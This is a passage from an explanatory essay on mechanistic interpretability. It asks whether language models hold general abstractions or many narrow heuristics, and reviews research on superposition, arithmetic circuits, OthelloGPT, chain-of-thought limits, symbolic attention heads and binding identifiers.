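Other entries represent something less concrete than a bridge. One is active on the names of computer functions that perform addition, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers forced it to be active for a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3, their sum. This feature fits the definition of an abstraction well because it stays the same regardless of the function's name or the numbers being added.

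However, the millions of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are not a count of its abstractions, because the researchers set the size of each dictionary in advance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. For example, a single San Francisco entry in the smallest corresponds to eleven in the largest. But even the largest had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. Shi and colleagues also report that dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A convincing label for a feature is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model holds that abstraction.

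Nobody yet has a reliable count of the features in any large model, but the way prediction error falls as models get wider gives indirect evidence that features overlap. If these overlaps cause much of the error, it should fall about as $1/d$, where $d is the model's width, like the average squared overlap. Shi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that error in open language models falls as $1/d^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. But that analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the last step, where the model turns its activity into token probabilities. Some concepts also occupy several dimensions or lie along curves, so counting directions would miss part of what a model represents. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixtures of experts, but Shi and colleagues could find no direct test of this.

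### One concept in three languages

If a model stored "small" separately for each language, it would need many more features, and what it learned in English would be of little use in Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. The model combined the operation (find the opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer.

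They could change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language separately. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in whichever language it was prompted in. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the early features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym swap needed about six times the features' normal strength, so the edited model was in a rather unnatural state. Even so, it is hard to see how an edit derived from English could work in Chinese if the two languages had entirely separate mechanisms.

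Languages share only some of these features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations, and found that the overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. The shared features also had stronger direct connections to English output words, so English remained something of a default.

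### Computing takes more room than storing

A network that stores "the customer is a child" and "the ticket is for a museum" must still compute a new feature, the AND of the two, to determine that a discount applies. The obvious design uses one neuron for each pair of features, or about 500 billion neurons for a million features.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a design that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A later layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features. Other pairs activate some of these neurons too, but their effect largely averages out if few features are active. For $m$ features, the number of neurons grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million features, before logarithmic factors,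 which can be enormous. In one version that Shi and colleagues discuss, the number of neurons grows as $(\log_2 m)^8$, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The result establishes that neurons can share this work, but it provides little evidence of how well they share it in networks of realistic size.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to derive an upper limit on how many such ANDs a network can compute. Suppose the same architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of $M$ ANDs, depending on its weights. Even if the pairs are fixed, they can be ordered in $M!$ ways, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 M!$ bits, or about $M \log_2 M$. A network with $n$ neurons in each of a fixed number of layers has on the order of $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network can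 compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ new features, although it can store a number exponential in $n$. The paper also describes a network that comes close to this limit when very few input features are active.

Although the gap is large, the counting argument still puts the limit at about a billion arbitrary ANDs for a network with 32 billion weights and one usable bit per weight.

Neither result guarantees that ordinary training finds such solutions, though Elhage and colleagues did train a network that computed the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues recount another case, in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training targets had included an extra linear term,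 and that the advantage vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the term and found that the network, like the baseline, handled half the features and ignored the rest.

Changing how training penalized errors produced real sharing. The usual squared error allowed the network to fail completely on half the features. Raising errors to the fourth power penalized large ones much more heavily, and the network spread its work so that each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So whether a network computes in superposition seems to depend on the details of the task and the training, and how much large language models do it is unknown. Finding a readable AND inside a model doesn't settle the question, because even random networks make such combinations readable without using them.

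### Four tasks in one small network

A small experiment gives a concrete picture of unrelated procedures sharing the same weights. Yudin (2026), in *Four algorithms in one tiny brain*, trained a transformer with 4.8 million weights on four tasks: division and addition on a clock with 149 hours, picking the larger of two numbers, and deciding whether a sum is odd or even. Five networks with different random starts all reached at least 98% accuracy on every task. The tasks came together at different times, after about 250 training steps for the larger number, 2,800 for odd or even, 4,200 for division and 5,300 for addition. (Such late jumps go by the name of grokking.)

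The network arranged each task's answers differently. For addition, the answers lay on a ring in their ordinary order. The answers for division also lay on a ring, but this showed only after Yudin reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Every nonzero number on this clock is a power of one fixed number, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent, so dividing two numbers amounts to subtracting their exponents. For picking the larger number, the answers lay along a curve, and for telling odd from even, they were two points on a line. The ring for addition looked like noise in the coordinates that suited division.

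Addition and the odd-or-even task did share one direction, and Yudin thinks addition came last because it could not use that direction until the odd-or-even task had settled. Division and addition are more relevant to whether networks learn general methods. Yudin describes their procedures as the same machinery in different coordinates, so the network seems to have learned one idea twice. It may have needed two versions because the ring for division has 148 positions (zero is left out) and the ring for addition has 149. This evidence comes from one author's note on clean arithmetic, in a network with ample room for four tasks. It shows that separate procedures can coexist, but not that language models keep theirs separate.

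### Room for either kind of method

There is a strong case that one network can hold a great many abstractions. The geometry allows it, small networks do it, and researchers have found and manipulated large numbers of features in commercial models. But a network with this capacity could hold a collection of narrow methods as easily as a general one. The network of 1,000 perfect solvers would fit, and so would a single circuit that orders prices, tennis players and pottery.

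Limits on how much a network can compute may favour general methods somewhat. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to arbitrary lists, where the weights have to specify each item. A regular pattern such as "every pair" takes very little to specify, so a fixed computation that follows one can fall outside the limit. This saving adds to the room saved by sharing a circuit, but only where tasks have a common structure and training can find it. Where tasks have no common structure, a network with room for a billion arbitrary combinations can still hold many special cases.

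Even a feature with many uses may do something narrow. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active in plain sums, in a table of astronomical observations, and in a journal citation where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. When they replaced this feature in the citation with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature doesn't depend on what the numbers measure, so it is an abstraction. But it is only one entry in a memorized addition table, and the model needs other entries for other digits.

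## Evidence that models combine many narrow methods

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is a small piece of evidence for the first hypothesis, that a model contains many narrow methods and little else. Researchers have found plenty of similar evidence inside trained networks. But as language models grow, their average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, and it isn't obvious why a collection of separate skills would improve that way.

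### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text breaks down into many skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Some quanta come up far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

Number the skills from the most to the least used, and suppose that a randomly chosen prediction depends on skill $k$ with probability

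$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly skills become rare, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To keep things simple, each prediction depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the prediction from $b$ to $a$. After the first $n$ skills, the average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

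The last step replaces the sum with the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity, which is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to network size, so the loss above $a$ falls as the same power of network size.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open models. Taken at face value, this means halving the remaining loss requires about 4,200 times as many skills. The 10,000th skill would matter for roughly one prediction in 270,000, so the average loss would hardly change even if the network learned it suddenly.

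Researchers tested the idea by training small networks on 500 artificial subtasks. Each input specified a subtask and supplied 100 bits, and the network had to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits, different for each subtask, was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask rather abruptly, the common ones mostly before the rare ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. The experiment is a proof of concept, because the researchers designed the subtasks to be separate.

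The results were less clear on real text. The Pythia models improved on some tokens at one particular size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single skill, but on most tokens they improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This is plausible, but gradual improvement in one skill could look much the same. Other theories also predict power laws, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for this theory. Even if models do learn in discrete pieces (quanta), the pieces need not be narrow, because one can be anything from a single fact to an algorithm that works everywhere.

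### Skills that depend on other skills

The simple version of the theory treats skills as independent. This is a serious weakness, because a network that can reuse one skill to learn another has something closer to a general method. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give the example of learning to compute $x^8$. Doing so directly may be hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times. They therefore estimate the time to learn a skill $q$ as

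$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that require the skill and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do.

However, networks don't always reuse earlier skills. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with one further computation. When child examples were 1.1 times as common as parent examples, the networks learned the parents first. When they were 5 times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently through direct shortcuts. The tasks were the same in both cases, so changing how often each appeared in training was enough to change whether the networks built on an earlier skill or bypassed it. They haven't tested this on language models.

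There is some evidence that language models also learn tasks in a particular order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones through the training of open models from four families. One composite task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines forming the "-ing" form with capitalizing it. The order in which tasks reached a fixed level of accuracy was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and copying came first. The composite task reached that level no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3.

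Most of this fits the view that models build complex skills from simpler ones. The 22 exceptions count against any strict version of that view, although a model may have partly learned a skill before it passed the test for it. Learning a complex skill later doesn't prove that the model reused simpler ones, because it would probably learn a harder task later even if it learned it from scratch.

Learning one skill can affect when a network learns another, even if the two share no content. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to improve rapidly on it once it had learned the common one. They explain this as competition: while the common task still produces large errors, it dominates the updates to the weights. So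 when skills appear in a regular order, the reason may be that some depend on others, that they compete, or that some are more common in the training data. According to work that Minniti and colleagues cite, broad training can also supply the prerequisites of a narrow skill.

### A subtraction in Llama 3

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looks closely at one skill, arithmetic, mainly in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. This model reads each whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token. With numbers up to 300, it gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right in a single pass.

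To find the circuit, the researchers patched the activations of one attention head or MLP block at a time from an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", into problems such as "226 − 68 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Six heads were enough for subtraction, and three served all four arithmetic operations by copying the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. The MLP blocks did most of the remaining computation. When everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation, the circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance, averaged over the four operations.

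A probe could read the correct answer at the final position only from layer 16 onwards, so they looked at individual neurons in the later MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per block, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result:

- a range, such as results between 150 and 180
- a remainder, such as results divisible by 8
- a pattern of digits, such as results with a 5 in the tens place
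- two equal numbers, in which case a subtraction neuron raises the score of 0

For 226 − 68, the first MLP block adds information about simple properties of each number. One neuron is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. The three heads then copy the numbers and the minus sign to the final position. In layer 24, a neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range.

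This leaves 31 candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that a second neuron raises the scores of results ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Within the range, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of those only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. It therefore gets the highest total, although no single neuron identifies it. The real circuit adds up contributions of unequal strength from many more neurons.

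Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they tested it by ablation. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, such as those for problems whose first number is even, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. In a second test, they switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to each problem. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

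The second test confirms that the labels predict when a neuron matters, but it can't rule out that the neurons belong to a more organised procedure. Neurons whose pattern doesn't fit a problem are mostly inactive on it, so switching them off changes little whatever method the model uses overall. The word "heuristic" may also understate what these neurons do, because a neuron that detects a result between 150 and 180 is already using a rough subtraction.

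They also found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during Pythia-6.9B's training. The heuristics built up gradually, and even in the earliest version they examined, switching off the relevant ones ruined accuracy. But by the end of training, the model answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, so the result is little evidence about whether a better method would later replace the heuristics in a stronger model.

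### How Claude gets from 36 and 59 to 95

The two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the work of adding 36 and 59 more neatly. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path has to carry the one, and the rough estimate only has to be within about 5 of the correct sum.

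*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of feature in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for the last digit and the tens digit of the sum. These features are therefore probably not an artefact of the second network that Lindsey and colleagues trained to interpret Claude.

The model can also use the entries in this narrow table as steps in a longer calculation. Given a line of code that computes (4 + 5) × 3, it correctly produces 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but other features, which mark the type of expression, seem to make it use the 9 as an intermediate result instead.

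*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) argues for still more structure, with separate groups of neurons handling the units, tens and hundreds of a sum. The researchers looked for these groups in Llama 3 and Olmo 2. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer became 573. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

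The digit circuits are evidently real, but the patches failed about as often as they worked in the smaller model, and failed more often than they worked in the larger one. The main experiments also left out every sum with a carry, and without carries a three-digit addition is three separate lookups. Other work shows signs of something like carrying. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Wen and colleagues traced off-by-one errors in long additions to noise in an internal carry signal.

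These accounts can all be partly right. For example, a neuron that detects results with a 5 in the tens place is both a heuristic on its own and part of a circuit for the tens digit. Together, the studies provide good evidence that these models add and subtract without following the schoolbook procedure, but weaker evidence that their methods lack any overall organisation.

### A board without a general rule

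In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained only on lists of moves, given no information about the rules or the existence of a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%.

Probes showed that the network's internal activity contained information about the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the first linear probes, which looked for black, white and empty squares, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Later probes, which tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, exceeded 99% accuracy from the fourth layer on. When researchers edited the activity along the probes' directions, the predicted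 moves changed to fit the edited board, so the network was using this information.

The result holds for other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and concludes that they all learned the layout of the board.

A board representation is an abstraction, since "my disc is on C4" means the same thing whatever moves led to it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the original network, found many local rules for computing this representation rather than one general rule for flipping discs. One local rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and in those cases later layers correct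 the mistake.

The network chooses legal moves in a similar way. Counting each board position separately, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about 75% of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern or a small group of patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares, for instance, are rarely legal early on.

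Singh and colleagues tested how much of the network such rules could explain. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The remaining neurons may do something more distributed, or follow rules too long for the trees to capture. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the network became much worse at predicting moves that were legal because of that pattern, and the effect was about 5 to 10 times as strong as for other patterns. Most of the affected moves kept a good part of their probability, so the network had other ways of finding them.

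So the network has one shared representation that it uses in every game, with many narrow rules on either side of it. This is closest to the mixture hypothesis. The case is unusual, though, because 25 million weights is a lot for Othello. The interim report raises the concern that this extra capacity let the network memorize rules that a language model would have to compress.

### Correct outputs from disorganised internals

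The Othello network has separate neurons for the same diagonal pattern in different parts of the board. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose that standard training tends to produce representations like this, which they call fractured entangled representations. "Fractured" means that the network splits what could have been one function into several redundant pieces. "Entangled" means that the pieces interfere with behaviours that ought to be independent of them.

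Ordinary tests may not detect that a model combines many narrow methods. As *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out, two networks can give the same outputs on familiar data but respond differently when someone changes their internals. If a network has ten copies of a rule, an update that corrects one copy may leave the other nine unchanged. Good scores on familiar problems would then be weak evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar ones.

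This hypothesis describes a tendency, and the evidence from language models is mixed. Claude uses the same feature for 6 plus 9 in sums, tables and citations, which is the opposite of fracture. But Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction in Llama 3 use mostly different neurons. Of the 100 most relevant neurons in a layer, the two operations shared about 19% for the units digit and 9% for the tens digit. That could be needless duplication, or the two operations may require different combinations of digits.

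### Why a single pass favours shallow methods

The design of transformers may partly explain why models combine many narrow methods. In a single pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a model with 64 layers can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on each other. But it can do a large amount of work in parallel within each layer.

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 swaps of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. Following the swaps in order takes 1,000 dependent steps, which is too many for a model with 64 layers. The model could instead combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in about 10 rounds, but that method is harder to find. With a fixed number of layers, it also fails once the list is long enough.

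Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers to circuits of simple logic gates. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer without a chain of thought, with a fixed number of layers and finite precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the circuits can grow wider with the input. If widely believed conjectures hold, many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, including the cup problem, lie outside this class.

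With a chain of thought, the model can write down the cups' positions after each swap, so each pass only has to handle one swap. The same paper proves that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) adds that chains whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length bring modest gains. Chains that grow in proportion to the input's length are enough for any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could do by reading the input once.

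*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports experiments in which writing out steps helped with inherently serial problems but not with problems that shallow circuits can solve. It also cites an older finding that the success rate of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation in a chain.

The theorems describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, not which weights training will produce. They also describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, so they don't show that a particular model will fail on a particular problem of ordinary size. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the architecture as allowing vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation. This favours shallow methods, which need few sequential steps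 but aren't necessarily narrow.

A reader of the interim report on Othello made this point with a standard adder from circuit theory. Take two binary numbers with digits $a_i$ and $b_i$, where position 0 is the lowest. The carry into position $i$ is

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\Big)$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and $\wedge$ means "and". In words, there is a carry if some lower position $j$ has two ones and every position in between has at least one. A circuit can check all these conditions at once. For 20-digit numbers it needs 210 of them, each about one pair of positions.

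The circuit adds any two 20-digit numbers correctly and can be described in a single line, but someone who examined its gates one by one would find 210 narrow rules and might well call them a bag of heuristics. Whether the Othello network is similar depends on whether its rules also follow from a short description. Some of them are only usually right, which suggests that they don't. But the network may have to rely on approximate rules, because following the board move by move would take up to 60 steps, each depending on the one before, and the network has only 8 layers.

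### Whether heuristics could be enough

It's unclear how far the arithmetic results apply to other kinds of reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues think arithmetic is a demanding test, because no heuristic covers every case and an exact algorithm exists. If models use heuristics even for arithmetic, they presumably also use them for other kinds of reasoning.

On the other hand, the neurons a model uses for arithmetic may reveal little about how it follows a legal argument. There are only about 90,000 pairs of whole numbers up to 300, and trillions of tokens of training text contain a great many sums, so a model has little need for an algorithm. Reading each number as a single token also hides the digits that the schoolbook method works on, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. The neurons are also fairly specialized. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier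 work in which removing them ruined arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact.

Different training can also produce a more unified method. In the network that *Assign and Add* (2026) examined, the same circuit adds two numbers whether the prompt gives them directly or assigns them to variables first. This is a small step towards generality, but transformers do seem able to learn addition as something other than a bag of heuristics.

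It's also uncertain whether these findings apply to larger models, because the Othello network is tiny and the language models in these studies are years old and far weaker than current ones. Nikankin and colleagues did find the same pattern of heuristics in Llama 3 70B as in the 8-billion-weight version, and they suggest that the larger model's heuristics may be more developed. These experiments also didn't cover reasoning in writing, which current models use for most of their harder work.

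Written reasoning also strengthens the argument that heuristics may be enough. To add numbers of any length on paper, a model needs only a table with 200 entries (two digits and a possible carry) and a rule for moving one column to the left. Each entry is as narrow as the ones in Claude, but the procedure is general. Perhaps human reasoning also consists of many simple rules and a way of applying them in new sequences.

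However, long chains of reasoning need reliable steps. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of 1,000 about 37%. A model using heuristics that are only usually right would therefore need some way to check its steps.

The argument also depends on how the heuristics combine. Llama's subtraction neurons add to the scores of possible answers. Adding scores works well for choosing among numbers, but it can't assemble a procedure that the network lacks. Claude comes closer to doing that when it calculates (4 + 5) × 3, because it uses the result of one lookup in another. For a collection of narrow methods to produce general reasoning, the parts that pass results along would have to work whatever the results are about.

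## Mechanisms that work on abstract roles

Older theories of reasoning used the term "symbols" for parts that do the same job whatever they are about. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that human-like abstraction needs built-in mechanisms for manipulating symbols, and that neural networks would need them too. Marcus had led the study in which infants seemed to learn patterns like ABA.

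Yang and colleagues look for two properties of symbol processing. The first is invariance, meaning that a variable has the same representation whatever fills it. The second is indirection, meaning that the variable points to content stored elsewhere. The spreadsheet formula "B2 × 2" has both properties. It stays the same when the number in B2 changes, and it contains the address of that number rather than the number.

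### Copying what came next

Language models contain a simpler mechanism with some of this character, the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a text mentions Aunt Sally and later contains "Aunt" again. The induction head finds the first "Aunt" and makes "Sally" more probable as the next word.

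The induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. At each position, the earlier head records the previous token, so the position of "Sally" carries the information "preceded by Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", the induction head finds the position with that record and copies "Sally". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer transformer with no MLP blocks. Switching off the induction heads in such a model damages its in-context learning. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

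An induction head works as well on random tokens as on ordinary words, so in one sense it doesn't depend on content. But it does need the current token to have appeared earlier in the text. In the puzzle with the lines "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe", the token "ixe" hasn't occurred before, so there is no earlier continuation to copy. The model has to find the tokens that filled the same role in the earlier lines.

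### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that models do this in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head.

Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, convert tokens to roles. At the third token of a complete line, such a head compares that token with the two before it. In simplified form, its output is

$$o = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are attention weights, which depend on how well the third token matches each earlier one, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values the head copies. In "iac ilege iac" the first token matches, so $a_1$ is large. If $v_1$ carried the token "iac", the head would simply copy it. In these heads, $v_1$ is supposed to carry only the information "first in the line". The output then amounts to "same as the first", or role A, and it is the same for "ptest yi ptest". The tokens determine which weight is large but don't appear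 in the output.

Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt, where they predict the role of the missing token. They attend to the third token of each complete line. That token has role A in both lines, so the heads predict role A for the missing token.

Retrieval heads in later layers convert the role back to a token. They use "role A" as a pointer to the token that fills it in the unfinished line, "ks", and copy that token.

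### Testing each stage separately

The early-layer patching described above moved the answer from "ks" towards "ixe". It tests the symbol abstraction heads because it changes a token's role but not the token itself. The answer shifted in the same way when Yang and colleagues copied middle-layer activity at the end of the prompt, where the symbolic induction heads are supposed to work.

To isolate the retrieval heads, the experiment used two prompts with the same rule but different last lines, "ks ixe" and "ixe ks". Both call for role A, but the answer is "ks" in the first and "ixe" in the second. Copying activity at the end of one prompt into the other now changed the answer when done in late layers. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that the model selects a role before it selects a token.

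The heads also attended mostly where the hypothesis predicts, but their outputs matched it less closely. If a head represents only roles, its outputs for two prompts should be similar whenever the role is the same, whatever the tokens are. For symbolic induction heads, the measured similarities correlated at 0.69 with this prediction and at 0.03 with the prediction for a head that represents only tokens. For symbol abstraction heads, the figures were 0.56 and 0.24, so their outputs retain some information about the particular tokens. For both kinds of head, a probe trained on one set of tokens could still tell role A from role B on entirely different tokens more than 98% of the time. The outputs therefore contain a component that represents the role regardless of which token fills it, mixed with other information.

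The ablations described earlier, in Llama-3.1 70B, did similar damage whichever of the three kinds of head the researchers removed.

They repeated the patching on 12 more open models, for a total of 13 from four families. All nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect after ten examples, and all nine had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had heads that scored as symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. This is only weak evidence that the ability depends on the mechanism, because the GPT-2 models are also older and smaller than all the others and may have failed for several reasons.

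### Function vectors

In 2024, Todd and colleagues gave a language model many prompts that each contained a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged the activity of certain attention heads across those prompts. They called this average a function vector. When they added it to the model's activity on a new prompt without examples, the model tended to perform the task.

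Yang and colleagues found that function vectors come largely from symbolic induction heads. Across heads in Llama-3.1 70B, function vector scores and symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation between symbolic induction scores and ordinary induction scores was only 0.11, so despite the shared name, these are mostly different heads. The two kinds may still share an origin, because Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the heads behind function vectors often start out in training as induction heads.

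When Yang and colleagues measured function vectors at the third token of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, the scores were related to the symbol abstraction heads (0.47) but not to the symbolic induction heads (0.06). They think the model first works out the rule within each example and then combines the results.

A function vector for "opposite" is an abstraction, since it applies to "small" as well as to "rich". It is less clear whether a model that uses function vectors has a general method. The network of 1,000 solvers could also use one vector per solver, and each vector would then only select a narrow method. The ABA rule is different because the heads derive the role from relations among tokens that the model has almost certainly never seen together.

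### Keeping track of what goes with what

A retrieval head can use role A as a pointer only if the model has attached that role to "ks". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it comes up whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model gives each pair a label, called a binding identifier, and adds it to the representations of both members. For pair number $k$, with person $e$ and country $a$, the two representations are

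$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where the $f$ vectors stand for the person and the country, and the $b$ vectors for the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. The labels are the same whoever the people are.

If this is right, subtracting one label and adding the other should change who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over many texts, then swapped the labels of the two countries in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now places Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the labels of the two people had the same effect. When they made both swaps at once, accuracy returned to at least 97%. This result is the most convincing because two edits that merely damaged the model would not cancel out. Adding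 random vectors instead had almost no effect.

They found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and identifiers taken from one task worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different method. Li and Webb have since found that small networks trained from scratch can also develop binding identifiers if the training data are varied enough.

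Most of this work used texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that looking up answers by their order in the list becomes unreliable. Suppose one prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, followed by a question about what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Ann comes second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the model's activity at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If the model looks up answers by their order, the answer to the first prompt should become "jam", which is second in that list. If it looks up the name, the answer should be "ale", which goes with Ann in the first prompt. If it has already found a pointer to the answer word, the answer should be "pie".

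The models used all three methods. In a small Gemma model given 20 clauses, order determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right one. A formula combining the three methods agreed 95% with the model's probabilities, and all nine models studied used a similar mixture.

Order in the list is the most abstract of the three, because "second" means the same thing whatever the names and foods are. It is also the one that breaks down as the list gets longer, and the model then relies more on the particular words. Models seem to have content-free labels, but only a limited number of sharply distinct ones.

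### Roles in sentences, sums and code

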